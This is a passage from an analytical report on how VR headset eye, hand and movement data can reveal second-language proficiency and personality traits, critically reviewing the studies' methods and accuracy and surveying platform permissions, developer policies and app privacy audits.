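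Even a simple count of eye fixations differs between learners and native speakers. Frenkel, Falah and colleagues (2026), in *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading*, give totals for two collections of English reading data. In the first, learners made 1.88 fixations per word and native speakers made 1.29. In the second, learners made 1.67 and native speakers made 0.97. The last figure can be below one because skilled readers skip many short words.

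To find out how strongly word difficulty affects one reader, a program can fit an equation to that person's reading times:

reading time = a + b × length + c × frequency + d × surprisal

Here b is the extra time the reader needs for each additional letter, and c and d are the changes in reading time for each unit increase in word frequency and surprisal. A model can then use these numbers as features, just as it uses the summary statistics for head and hand movement.

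### Comparing learners with native readers

Berzak, Katz and Levy (2018), in *Assessing Language Proficiency from Eye Movements in Reading*, were the first to turn these differences into a language score. They used eye-movement recordings of 145 learners of English, whose first languages were Chinese, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish, and 37 native speakers. Each person read 156 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, one at a time, and answered a yes-or-no question after each. Of these sentences, 78 (about 900 words in total) were the same for everyone, and the rest were different for each person.

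The learners also took the grammar and listening sections of the Michigan English Test, which have 50 questions. Fifty-three of them had reported a recent score on TOEFL, a widely used English test, or on a related test whose scores the researchers converted to the TOEFL scale.

One of the two methods, called EyeScore, measures how closely a learner reads like a native speaker. The researchers describe each reader by a list of features, rescale them so that all have the same spread among learners, and average the native speakers' lists. A learner's score is the cosine similarity between the learner's list v and the native average n:

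EyeScore = (v · n) / (|v| × |n|)

EyeScore is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers adjusted the features for reading speed so that fast readers would not score well just for being fast. Calculating EyeScore doesn't require learners' test results, so anyone with gaze recordings of native speakers and a group of learners could do it.

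The other method predicts a test score directly using ridge regression, which gives each feature a weight and keeps the weights small so the model does not fit quirks of the training data. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual test scores for the best set of features, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Method and test | Learners tested | Sentences that others had also read | Sentences nobody else had read |
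|---|---|---|---|
| EyeScore, Michigan test | 88 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| EyeScore, TOEFL | 53 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Regression, Michigan test | 57 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Regression on reading speed only, Michigan test | 57 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The 0.70 result depends on knowing how long other people spent on each word of the same sentences. On new sentences, the regression was off by an average of 4.11 points out of 50, compared with 4.82 when predicting the average score for everyone. With 57 people, the correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value between about 0.26 and 0.67.

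A correlation is hard to compare with the accuracies for sex. If both scores follow a bell curve and an observer only wants to know whether someone is in the better half of learners, then:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 67%, and 0.7 gives 75%. A guess based on gaze is clearly better than a coin toss but often wrong about individuals. *Research directions in eye-tracking methodology for second language research* similarly found that eye movements predicted learners' reading ability "to some extent, but certainly not fully". Established tests don't agree perfectly either. Scores on the Michigan test and TOEFL had a correlation of 0.74 among the learners who had taken both.

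### From single sentences to whole passages

People seldom read isolated sentences with a quiz after each one. Frenkel and colleagues repeated the analysis on longer texts with many more people, using two datasets. MECO L2 covers 1,106 learners with 18 first languages, who read up to 12 short informational texts. OneStopL2 covers 278 learners with 10 first languages, who read newspaper articles. In OneStopL2, 154 learners read normally, and the other 124 saw a question before each passage and looked for the answer.

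The researchers compared gaze with scores on LexTALE, a vocabulary test, and on a 100-question Michigan placement test. For MECO L2, they also combined spelling, vocabulary and word-reading tests into one composite score. They tested each model only on people whose data had not been used to train it.

The next table shows the average error, in points, when the texts, too, were new to the model. It covers normal reading and gives the best result from three sets of gaze features.

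| Test and dataset | Giving everyone the average score | Reading speed only | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexTALE, MECO L2 | 9.92 | 8.52 | 8.14 |
| Composite, MECO L2 | 11.37 | 9.95 | 9.39 |
| LexTALE, OneStopL2 | 10.25 | 9.62 | 8.57 |
| Michigan, OneStopL2 | 7.40 | 6.14 | 5.82 |

Gaze features did best every time, but in three of the four rows, reading speed alone gave more than 70% of the improvement. Reading speed's correlation with the tests was between 0.44 and 0.48 on new texts, much higher than in 2018. Frenkel and colleagues suggest that the earlier readers may have reread each sentence to prepare for the question, which would have hidden their natural speed. Gaze features raised the correlation for the Michigan test from 0.47 to 0.57.

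When the model had data from other people reading the same MECO L2 texts, the correlation between its predictions and LexTALE scores rose to 0.62. That is about as good as could be expected, since LexTALE's correlation with the other tests was 0.55 in one dataset and 0.61 in the other. Replacing ridge regression with more complex models made little difference. TabPFN-3, a neural network for tabular data, did slightly better on MECO L2 and about the same on OneStopL2. LightGBM, which uses decision trees, was no better on MECO L2 and tended to be worse on OneStopL2.

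The results generalise well to new readers and new texts of the same kind, but less clearly to people searching a text for an answer. Frenkel and colleagues conclude that EyeScore is robust to this kind of reading, but in their own results on new texts, reading speed correlated at 0.59 with LexTALE, while EyeScore reached at most 0.51. Regression models still benefited somewhat from gaze data. The new texts were also fairly similar to the old ones, as all were informational passages or news articles in English.

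HSE University's *sequential bilingualism* page gives a far higher figure for MECO L2. Shalileh and colleagues used gaze and demographic information to account for 89.9% of the variation in English level, which implies a correlation of about 0.95. Frenkel and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.85 between overall IELTS and TOEFL scores, and both are full-length English tests. It would be surprising if gaze data from a few minutes of reading correlated more closely than that with a test score. The demographic information may explain much of the result, and evaluation leakage could produce a similar figure.

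### Guessing the first language

The sentence recordings in the 2018 study came from an earlier attempt to predict learners' first language, *Predicting Native Language from Gaze* (Berzak, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017). Its model chose correctly among four languages 71% of the time when everyone read the same sentences, and 51% of the time when each person read different ones. Always guessing the most common language would have been right 26% of the time. With different sentences, the model separated Spanish from Japanese speakers with 85% accuracy but could not tell Spanish from Portuguese speakers at all.

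The researchers proposed that people carry habits from their first language into English. As evidence, they found that the model confused two groups more often when the groups' first languages were more alike.

Skerath, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *Native Language Prediction from Gaze*, tried to reproduce both findings with 149 readers from MECO L2, in seven groups with first languages including Estonian, Finnish and Hebrew. They predicted readers' native language with 81% accuracy, against a baseline of 15%, although each person had read only 595 words. They did not reproduce the link with language similarity, because the correlation between similarity and the model's confusion of languages was just 0.06.

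The 81% accuracy may be partly an artefact. Native English speakers were one of the seven groups, and the model rarely confused them with learners. More importantly, 12 laboratories collected the data. If most speakers of a language were recorded in the same laboratory, a model could identify the laboratory from its equipment or calibration without detecting any reading habit. The 2017 study is less open to this objection because it used one model of eye tracker throughout. *NLIR-BERT* (2026) describes a further replication and a newer type of classifier, but it also uses MECO L2 and so has the same problem.

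### Nationality, education and slow readers

If a model can guess someone's first language, it can guess their English level from the average for that group. It might rate Dutch speakers highly because the Dutch speakers in the training data scored well. This would work on average but misjudge a Dutch beginner.

The risk was small in the sentence recordings. The four first-language groups had average scores between 40.3 and 42.4 out of 50, and individual scores varied much more. A model given only each person's first language would reach a correlation of about 0.13 with Michigan test scores. Berzak and colleagues also kept all 36 Portuguese speakers out of the training data for the regression. Frenkel and colleagues tested each MECO L2 reader on a model trained on everyone else, including people with the same first language, so group averages could have improved those predictions.

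EyeScore has a different bias because it uses native English reading as the ideal. Frenkel and colleagues found that people whose first language resembles English scored higher than others with the same test result. The effect was fairly weak, and they could remove most of it by subtracting the expected advantage for each first language. This correction barely changed EyeScore's correlation with the tests, but it requires knowing the person's first language.

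Reading speed is harder to separate from language skill. Some people read slowly in every language, and a native speaker with dyslexia may make long fixations and look back often. In MECO L2, EyeScore had a correlation of about 0.93 between two halves of the same person's reading, but reading speed was just as consistent, so this doesn't show that EyeScore measures language skill. A better check would be to record the same people in their first language and see whether they read more slowly in English. A headset used in both languages could provide that comparison.

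Education affects both reading and English, and these studies provide little evidence about people with less education. The MECO L2 learners had English instruction in higher education, and most learners in the sentence study were at intermediate to advanced level. Testing such narrow groups can also make gaze look less informative than it would be in the general public. If the standard deviation of English level doubled while the relationship and the size of the errors stayed the same, a correlation of 0.50 would become 0.76. Some of that increase might reflect schooling rather than English level.

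### From the laboratory to the headset

The laboratory trackers in these studies typically recorded the eye 1,000 times a second, while the VR headset in Tricomi and colleagues' study recorded it 120 times a second, or about once every 8 milliseconds. That rate is coarse for studying a single eye jump but good enough to time a 250-millisecond fixation, especially when a model averages over hundreds of words.

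Accuracy is more of an obstacle. One degree of the visual field covers three or four letters of ordinary print, so the typical headset error of 1.1 to 1.2 degrees, or about four letters, is enough to assign a fixation to the wrong word. However, Bozkir and colleagues cite measurements in which repeated readings varied by only about 0.2 to 0.6 degrees, so part of the error is a steady offset that software could correct if it had the positions of the lines of text. Both the error and the variation were larger for people wearing glasses.

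Text in a headset also looks different. Lee, Healey and Manocha (2022), in *VRDoc*, built tools that let readers magnify and scroll text with their eyes. In tests with 13 people, the tools made reading in VR more efficient and less tiring. Larger letters make it easier to tell which word someone is looking at, but magnifying and scrolling change how the eyes move, so a model trained on laboratory data might misjudge headset users' language level. An app with such tools would also have a legitimate reason to collect gaze data and match it to the text.

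Researchers have already recorded reading in headsets. *GazeBaseVR, a large-scale, longitudinal, binocular eye-tracking dataset collected in virtual reality* (2022) describes a task in which people read a passage of easy non-fiction, usually for about 50 seconds, and then answered a question. The question was only there to make people read carefully, and the researchers discarded the answers, so the dataset has no labels for comprehension from this task. Each prediction from MECO L2 used about 800 words. Few games require that much reading, but a virtual office or a language course easily could.

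An observer who doesn't know the text faces a bigger problem, because they can measure fixation times and backward jumps but can't calculate the effects of word length, frequency or surprisal. They may not even know whether the person is reading English. When Frenkel and colleagues tested "any text", their model had no gaze data for the new passages, but it was still given every word. Losing the word effects might matter less than it seems, because six simple averages, such as fixation time and the share of words skipped, predicted Michigan scores almost as well as the more detailed features. But the researchers calculated those averages word by word, and they did not test how well the averages predict scores when the words are unknown.

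An app's developer normally knows what text it displays and doesn't necessarily need an eye tracker. The app can divide the number of words on a panel by the time until the user closes it. In ordinary passage reading, this reading speed could provide much of the information that gaze does, though skimming or stopping to chat would distort the estimate.

### Movement and conversation

The evidence that head, hand or body movement reveals second-language level is very thin. The closest result is from the avatar experiment, where observers could tell native English speakers from others better than chance, but this distinction cannot rank learners by level.

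Mental effort during listening might also indicate language level, since a weak listener probably has to work harder. *Identification of Language-Induced Mental Load from Eye Behaviors in Virtual Reality* (2023) describes an attempt to detect mental effort from pupil size and blinks while people in VR listened to speech. Effort would be an ambiguous sign of language level, because a difficult topic or a noisy room also increases it.

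Conversation seems more promising, since learners may look to others for help or hesitate before speaking. *Practicing a Second Language Without Fear* (2025) presents ConversAR, a mixed reality system in which learners talk with a group of computer-controlled characters. Some participants listened closely to work out when to join in. The researchers suggest that future versions could adjust the pressure on learners according to their behaviour, which would require some estimate of how they are coping. The researchers did not try to predict language level from head turns or gaze.

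A conversation app would usually have more direct evidence of language level than movement, because it needs the microphone. Berzak and colleagues note that researchers have been building systems to score learners' speech and essays for decades, and that TOEFL already uses one for essays. Movement may add little if an observer can hear what someone says.

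## Predicting personality traits

Personality is harder to infer than sex, partly because it has no natural categories. Most people, for example, are near the middle of the extraversion scale. Researchers can't measure extraversion directly with a headset, as they can height, or test it with an exam, as they can English, so they have to ask people about themselves.

Traits also show only in some situations. A tidy person and an untidy one look much the same while they wait for a lift, and someone who worries a lot may walk normally until the ground looks unsafe. A recording made in other situations may contain no sign of the trait, however good the sensors are.

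### The limit set by the questionnaire

Questionnaire scores contain some chance variation. People misread a statement, or answer it with last week in mind. Psychologists describe this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It runs from 0 to 1. Behaviour in a headset is a noisy measurement too, since the same person may explore a virtual room eagerly on Monday and wearily on Tuesday. Noise on either side lowers the correlation that a researcher can observe:

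observed r = true r × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the label)

Suppose that looking around a lot would correlate at 0.4 with openness if a researcher could measure both perfectly. If the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.6 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the researcher will observe a correlation of only 0.4 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.28. Recruiting more people would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.4.

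The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. This assumption can fail when people fill in the questionnaire straight after the session, because a bad mood might affect both measurements. The observed correlation would then be higher, but part of it would reflect mood rather than the trait.

### What "75% accurate" implies

When a study splits a trait at the median into high and low scorers, the formula that turned correlations into accuracies for language level applies again, as long as the researcher splits the model's guesses at the median too. A correlation of 0.3 gives an accuracy of 60%, and the 0.28 from the example gives 59%. The formula also works backwards, so a reader can check what a published accuracy would require:

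r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

An accuracy of 75% requires a correlation of 0.71. An accuracy of 85% requires a correlation of 0.89, which is higher than the 0.85 correlation between scores on the English exams IELTS and TOEFL.

The formula also shows that high/low labels are unstable. Two equally good questionnaires for the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, correlate at 0.8, so they would put about 80% of people in the same half. The other 20% would switch between "high" and "low" even though their personality hadn't changed.

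### Shopping for snacks and shoes

In *Recognizing Personality Traits Using Consumer Behavior Patterns in a Virtual Retail Store*, Khatri, Marín-Morales and colleagues (2022) had 60 people aged 18 to 36 freely explore a virtual shop with seven shelves for up to four minutes, then buy snacks with a budget of €5 and shoes with a budget of €180. The equipment tracked their gaze, head and hands, and the software logged which products they picked up. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire with six questions per personality trait.

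The researchers dropped three people whose gaze data were corrupted. They split the other 57 at the median of each trait and trained a support vector machine, a model based on the boundary that best separates two groups. They tested it by cross-validation with ten groups of people. With all the data combined, accuracy was 79% to 85%.

Khatri and colleagues also published Cronbach's alpha for each trait, which estimates reliability from how consistently people answer the questions about that trait. It ranged from 0.55 for agreeableness to 0.80 for neuroticism. From these values, the formulas above give two benchmarks for the model. The first is how often a second, equally reliable questionnaire would put people in the same half as the original. The second is the accuracy someone would get if they knew everyone's true trait exactly, which is below 100% because some of the labels are wrong.

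| Trait | Always guessing the larger group | Second questionnaire | Perfect knowledge of the trait | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 53% | 74% | 81% | 79% |
| Agreeableness | 53% | 68% | 76% | 85% |
| Conscientiousness | 51% | 74% | 81% | 81% |
| Neuroticism | 58% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Openness | 53% | 76% | 82% | 79% |

The model predicted questionnaire scores for agreeableness more accurately than perfect knowledge of the trait would allow. For every trait, its predictions matched the questionnaire scores at least as closely as a second questionnaire would have. It is hard to believe that a few minutes of shopping in a shop with no other people reveal agreeableness better than a questionnaire does.

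Sampling error could explain part of this. With 57 people, an accuracy of 85% is compatible with a true value between about 74% and 92%, and the reliability estimates are uncertain too. Khatri and colleagues advise caution about agreeableness, because answers to the questions about it were not very consistent with one another in their sample. But sampling error is a less convincing explanation when the accuracies for all five traits are close to or above their limits.

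The researchers' feature selection is a more likely cause. They kept up to 50 features that best separated high from low scorers, then cut these to ten or fewer by testing which ones could be removed from the support vector machine. They describe both steps before the final cross-validation and don't mention setting aside any participants from the start. If they used all 57 people for the selection, the test participants' labels influenced which features were chosen.

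The results fit that explanation. Data on where people walked contained fewer than 50 features, so they did not go through the first cut. With the three tasks combined, these data gave the lowest accuracy for every trait, between 64% and 71%. The results don't confirm it, though, because walking may reveal less than gaze does.

The labels are also misleading. The "low" group for agreeableness averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, above the midpoint, so the model was separating very agreeable people from fairly agreeable ones.

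### Ninety minutes in a virtual office

In *Feasibility of virtual reality and machine learning to assess personality traits*, Parra Vargas, Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues (2024) simulated office life in a 90-minute session. Participants answered emails, chatted with colleagues and attended meetings with four virtual co-workers, including an organiser, a logical type and a passive one. At each discussion point, participants said what they thought and picked the closest of several written answers.

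The researchers turned each session into 63 variables about decisions, such as where someone sat at the meeting table, and 110 about gaze, such as how long they looked at one colleague while another was speaking. They split 77 people at the median score for each trait on a 60-item questionnaire and tried five types of model. They also kept a small group of participants out of the whole process for a final test, which is a clear improvement on the shop study.

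The paper describes a test group of ten people, but the published percentages only make sense for groups of 12 or 13. For example, an accuracy of 85% is impossible with ten people, but 11 out of 13 rounds to 85%. The table shows the counts that fit the published figures.

| Trait | Right in the final test | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 11 of 13 | 85% | 55–98% |
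| Agreeableness | 10 of 12 | 83% | 52–98% |
| Conscientiousness | 10 of 13 | 77% | 46–95% |
| Neuroticism | 9 of 12 | 75% | 43–95% |
| Openness | 9 of 12 | 75% | 43–95% |

Across the five traits, the models were right in 49 of 62 cases. Coin tosses would almost never do that well, even allowing for some people probably appearing in several rows. If the test results played no part in choosing among the five types of model, this is decent evidence that behaviour in the virtual office was related to personality. It is poor evidence of how strong the relationship was, because the interval for extraversion includes an accuracy of 60%, which needs a correlation of only about 0.3.

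It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the sensors. Parra Vargas and colleagues wrote the answer options to represent different personality styles, so picking one is a bit like answering a personality questionnaire. Gaze supplied at least half of the features in every final model, and 11 of the 12 for conscientiousness, but Parra Vargas and colleagues did not report how well gaze would predict the traits without the decisions. This matters little to an attacker, since a game's developer records both gaze and decisions.

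### PersonalityScanner

*PersonalityScanner* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the VR studies. In it, 150 people acted out their first day at a company in three ten-minute tasks: riding a lift with strangers, tidying a desk, and giving a short welcome speech. Computer-controlled colleagues talked to them and kept eye contact. While participants were tidying, the software sometimes messed up the desk without warning. The researchers observed that conscientious people tended to start over, while people who were only pretending to be conscientious were more likely to give up.

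The team recorded ten kinds of data, including speech, facial expressions, gaze and body pose. The pose came from an external depth camera, which an ordinary headset does not have. A transformer then predicted a continuous score for each trait.

| Trait | All signals | Body pose only | Comparison method using background data | Accuracy implied by the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 75% | 54% | 70% | 64% |
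| Conscientiousness | 67% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Extraversion | 76% | 56% | 74% | 64% |
| Agreeableness | 68% | 53% | 60% | 61% |
| Neuroticism | 61% | 53% | 56% | 61% |

The first three columns of percentages are published accuracies, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't define what counts as an accurate prediction of a continuous score. They also report the mean squared error, which averages 0.85. The errors are close to 1, which suggests that the scores were standardised, so that always predicting the average would give an error of 1. If so, the model explained about 15% of the variation in traits. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.38 and an accuracy of about 63% at classifying people as high or low on a trait, compared with the published average of 69%. The last column applies the same calculation to each trait.

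The comparison method, which relies wholly or partly on background facts such as age and gender, averaged 65%. The full set of signals was only four percentage points better, and body pose alone was much worse, at 54%. Most of the model's performance came from speech. Audio and the words spoken together gave 63%, and adding pose, face and interaction data in turn raised the average to 65%, 67% and 69%.

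The labels are a deeper problem, because three psychologists watched the participants during the tasks and revised their questionnaire results by majority vote where they thought it necessary. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this because people don't always describe themselves accurately. But if the psychologists lowered someone's conscientiousness score after seeing an untidy desk, a model that links untidy desks to low conscientiousness has partly learned the psychologists' opinion. The researchers also divided the recordings into ten-second clips before splitting them into training and test data, and do not say whether they kept all of each person's clips in the same set.

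### Conversation, visual search and typing

Conversations are a promising source of data on extraversion and agreeableness, since how long people look at a speaker depends partly on their personality. In a study they called a preliminary exploration, Genco, Altozano and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to classify traits during conversations with virtual humans. Ibragimov and colleagues put inferences of this kind in a category for behaviour, intent and preference, which covers 3 of the 62 attack papers in their review. *Analyzing Eye Movements in Interview Communication with Virtual Reality Agents* describes a similar system for job interviews, whose results would interest employers. Marín-Morales and Alcañiz worked on all three of the shop, office and conversation studies, so none of these is an independent check on the others.

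In *Prediction of Attention Groups and Big Five Personality Traits from Gaze Features* (Saboundji, Faragó and Firyaridi, 2024), thirty people did a search task with no social content. They looked for ten odd pictures among 260, once on an ordinary monitor and once in VR. Models trained on their eye movements predicted the Big Five better than chance in both settings, so the signal does not seem to depend on immersion.

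Hand movements may also help predict personality. Katifori, Lougiakis and Roussou (2022), in *Exploring the Effect of Personality Traits in VR Interaction*, found correlations between traits and the way 39 people picked up and positioned a virtual object. Liebers, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Personality Traits from Hand-Tracking and Typing Behavior in Extended Reality*, recorded 20 people typing on two days. Participants typed on a physical or virtual keyboard, both in full VR and in augmented virtuality, which brings parts of the real surroundings into the virtual scene. The best model explained 45% of the variation in personality scores (R² = 0.4456), and hand tracking contributed more than keystrokes.

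An R² of 0.45 means a correlation of 0.67, which would place about 73% of people on the correct side of a high/low split. With 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.86, and this is the best of several results. Recording on two days helps to show whether typing habits last, but it doesn't test the model on new people. A model trained on someone's hand data and questionnaire score from the first day could predict their score on the second day just by recognising their hands.

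A model can also predict personality from hand tracking indirectly, by inferring sex. Suppose women in a sample score 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism. A model that identifies women by their smaller hands and predicts "high" for all of them would be right about 58% of the time. That is higher than the average accuracy of any single signal in PersonalityScanner. A study of hands and personality therefore needs a baseline that uses only age and sex.

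Typing results may not carry over to other kinds of writing either. *Exploring the Impacts of HEXACO Personality Traits on Text Composition and Transcription* (2025) reports that different traits mattered when people composed their own text than when they copied someone else's. Extraversion had no strong link with either task.

### How early results held up outside the headset

Research on eye movements and personality began outside VR, and its early results have looked weaker with time. Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits*, recorded the eye movements of 42 people running an errand on a university campus and used the recordings to predict every Big Five trait except openness. But Bulling, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Society's *An eye to character* that the technology was far from identifying traits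 reliably without human help.

Tsigeman, Zemliak and colleagues (2024), in *AI can see you*, tried something similar with 35 adolescents in an interactive museum. They compared how well eight machine-learning methods predicted the Big Five and three darker traits, including Machiavellianism. According to PsyPost, some methods did better than chance, and extraversion and Machiavellianism were the most predictable traits. Predictions were best with recordings from the hallway and worst when these were combined with recordings from the museum. Eight traits, eight methods and three sets of recordings could give as many as 192 results, about ten of which would pass a 5% test by luck.

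The studies also differ in which traits could be predicted from gaze. Openness was the one trait that Hoppe and colleagues could not predict, but in the virtual shop it tied with agreeableness as the easiest. Extraversion was the easiest trait to predict in the museum and the hardest in the shop. Each setting may bring out different traits, but small samples and flexible methods would also produce inconsistent results like these.

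Smartphone research is further along, and its scores fell as samples grew. *Who's Who with Big-Five* (Chittaranjan, Blom and Gatica-Perez, 2011) analysed the phone use of 83 people and reported accuracies of up to 75.9%, which would require a correlation of about 0.73 on a high/low split. *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020) followed 624 people for 30 days and reported a median correlation of 0.37 for the broad traits, equivalent to about 62% accuracy on such a split. *Personality Trait Recognition Based on Smartphone Typing Characteristics in the Wild* (Kovačević, Holz and colleagues, 2023) still makes a stronger claim, concluding that typing reveals all five traits reliably. A month of phone records covers calls, travel and sleep, and it would be surprising if half an hour in a headset usually revealed twice as much.

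### Why staged situations might do better

It would be less surprising if the half hour were spent on activities chosen to reveal the trait. A VR designer can create a situation where a trait affects behavior and put everyone through the same one, whereas phone logs mostly record what people do when nothing in particular is testing them.

The clearest example is a virtual walk over ice that researchers ran and described in The Conversation. Participants crossed a grid of ice blocks that seemed to hang 200 metres above an alpine valley. Some blocks cracked underfoot. A few others looked just like the cracking ones but shattered when a participant stood on them with both feet, and the participant fell. Sensors on the feet let participants test a block with one foot first.

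Everyone became more careful as the number of bad blocks rose, but people who scored high on neuroticism changed the most. They tested more blocks with one foot and stood longer on safe ones when the threat was high. These differences might not have appeared in the sensor data if the same people had walked over solid ground. Ordinary headsets don't track the feet, but head position would also show how long someone spends on a block.

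This is an association within one group of participants, so we cannot tell from it how often the same rule would be right about new people. But the link makes psychological sense, unlike most of the machine-learning results. Neuroticism includes sensitivity to threat, so a psychologist would have predicted caution under threat. That makes the link more likely to hold in another sample than a set of ten features that a program picked from hundreds.

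The virtual shop results suggest the same thing, but less strongly. Extraversion was easiest to predict when people explored freely, at 74% compared with 69% and 61% in the two buying tasks. Neuroticism was easier to predict in the buying tasks, at 72% and 73% compared with 67%. The figures are probably too high, but the flawed feature selection was used for all three tasks and does not obviously explain why the two traits differ in this way.

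A situation that brings out the trait raises the true correlation, which extra recording time cannot do. In the earlier example, the true correlation was 0.4 and the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the same task until the behavioural measure was perfectly reliable would raise accuracy on a high/low split from 59% to 62%. A better task, with a true correlation of 0.6, would reach 64% without repetition. A game developer could both design a better task and repeat it, because players return to the same kinds of scene, whereas most of these studies recorded each person in a single session.

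## Who can obtain the data, what harm can follow and what the law says

In most published attacks on headset privacy, the attacker gets movement data through the normal working of the system, without stealing a password or tapping a network. Ibragimov and colleagues built a threat model from the studies they reviewed, and all of its routes to the data work this way. The headset records the wearer, apps receive the measurements, other users see the avatar move, and some players publish their recordings.

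### Four routes to the data

| Who gets it | Quality of the data | Permission from the wearer | Chance of tracing misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Best: the full stream, before any software can protect it | Only for optional features, such as eye tracking | The company is known and answerable in law, but outsiders can't see what it does internally |
| App developer | Good: abstracted measurements, sometimes only from certain sensors | Varies by platform and sensor | Low once the data are on the developer's server |
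| Another user | Poor from a video of the avatar, better from the numbers sent to draw it | None | Very low |
| Someone who downloads a recording | Whatever the recording preserves | None beyond the player's original consent to share | Almost none if the file is public |

The device maker also decides whether to switch on any software protection. The Quest Pro continually overwrites its gaze estimate, but if the headset crashes, Meta receives a log that may contain recent gaze data and the settings that calibrate the eye tracker to the wearer. Users can also choose to share additional data, which Meta uses to personalise their experience and improve its products.

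Android Authority's *Meta Quest headsets to start collecting 'anonymized' data after next update* (2024) reported that Meta had emailed Quest owners to say it would start collecting data on their hand and body movement, eye tracking and surroundings. It is unclear how detailed these data are. If they include long stretches of movement, removing the owner's name would not make them anonymous, because movement can identify people.

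Companies other than the developer can also have access to an app's data. Jarin and colleagues include Unity, whose software many developers use to build apps, among the third parties that could have the same permissions as the developer. They also mention ALVR, a third-party program that can record body and face data without asking for permission.

Another user who films an avatar to reconstruct its movements may get only a short clip, with furniture or other avatars blocking the view. A more skilled user can instead save the measurements that the game server sends to every player's device. Nair and colleagues note that apps and servers can reduce and compress the data at each step, so other users generally get a worse version than the device maker does. Their own study still identified people very well using only the kind of data that a game sends to a server or to other players.

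The easiest way to get the data is to download it. When Nair and colleagues obtained the BeatLeader archive, it held about 2.7 million recordings from 55,541 Beat Saber players, with a median of 14 per player. Ibragimov and colleagues cite a larger collection, assembled from publicly uploaded recordings, with up to 105,000 users. Each BeatLeader file also lists the player's equipment and settings, including height and handedness, so anyone who downloads one can read some attributes without inferring them.

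BeatLeader players install the extension themselves, know that it shares their recordings, and accept a privacy policy that allows data analysis. Most app users are told much less. But someone who uploads a recording to prove a high score may not expect a stranger to use it to guess their sex.

### What the platforms let apps see

According to Meta's *Learn about App Privacy data types*, apps on the Quest Pro must ask users before they receive eye tracking or facial expression data. The store page also shows whether an app supports hand and body tracking. The list of data types does not include the position of the headset and controllers, which every game needs.

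Apple is stricter about eye data. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the Vision Pro does not share eye input with apps, websites or Apple, and an app must ask for permission to get the shape and movements of the wearer's hands. Someone can therefore select a button by looking at it without the app learning where else they looked. Apple makes a narrow exception for apps that stream a scene from another computer. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, a reply on its developer forum, Apple explains that a separate component of such an app can receive eye data, that technical restrictions are meant to keep the data inside that component, and that the user must agree every time a session starts.

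On Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and glasses, apps must request access to eye, face and hand tracking while they are running, according to Google's *Understand permissions for XR*. Google's *ManifestPermission* also lists a permission for head tracking, but some apps that take over the wearer's whole view through OpenXR don't need it. Neither page lists a permission for controllers.

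SteamVR gives users less control than any of the other platforms. Jarin and colleagues found that it had no equivalent of Meta's permission checks for sensor data. Valve, which makes SteamVR, also supports eye tracking for games on its Steam Frame headset.

These rules protect some attributes better than others. A wearer who refuses eye tracking blocks the best-tested way to infer second-language proficiency, although an app can still measure how long a page of text stays open. Refusing eye tracking does not hide the wearer's height, which is the most obvious clue to sex.

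Platforms also limit what developers may do with the data they receive. Under Meta's *Developer Data Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, developers may use Quest sensor data to run and improve their apps, but may not sell the data or use it to identify people by their gait. They also may not profile people in a way that disadvantages them because of characteristics such as sex, gender identity or national origin.

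Meta's policy does not mention language level or personality. A language course could presumably infer a learner's level to choose suitable exercises, since this improves the app. Using the same inference to screen job applicants would be hard to fit within the permitted purposes. Players' choices in a game, such as their answers to a hidden personality test, may fall outside the policy because it excludes personal data that developers collect independently through their apps.

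Meta's enforcement is weaker than its rules. It can remove an app for any violation, but its right to inspect a developer's computer systems covers only data from Meta's own services, such as user IDs and email addresses. That right does not extend to sensor data, which Meta puts in a separate category. Meta also tells users that it does not control how other companies' apps use, store or share gaze data.

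### What audits of apps found

*A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the store pages and privacy policies of 6,565 apps in five VR stores. On Viveport, HTC's store, about 91% of apps had no privacy policy. Almost a third of the policies found in the five stores were not specific to VR, often because the developer had reused one written for another product.

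The researchers also searched the code of 802 free apps from Meta's and Pico's stores for requests for body, hand, eye or face data, then compared these requests with the apps' privacy policies. They found a mismatch in 17.5% of the apps from Meta's store and 18.3% of those from Pico's. Some policies mentioned data collection only in vague terms such as "sensor data".

A mismatch does not prove that an app misused data. The method finds code that could request the data, even if the app never runs that code, and it cannot show whether the data leave the headset. The software that read the policies also made errors in three of the 20 policies the researchers checked by hand.

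In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) ran 324 free Vision Pro apps for 20 minutes each and intercepted their internet traffic. Of the 247 apps that sent data, 188 sent at least one type that they had not properly disclosed. This data was mostly device information, identifiers and usage data, and much of it went to outside analytics and advertising companies.

The audit provides little evidence about movement data, though, because the researchers mounted the headset on a dummy head and controlled it with a simulated mouse and keyboard, so apps had no wearer's movements to send. The result matters for profiling because a company can use an identifier to connect what the same device does in different apps.

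### How separate guesses add up

Movement can link recordings of the same person even without such an identifier. Nair and colleagues trained a model on five minutes of data per person, and it identified the right player out of 55,541 with 94.33% accuracy from 100 seconds of movement and 73.20% from ten seconds.

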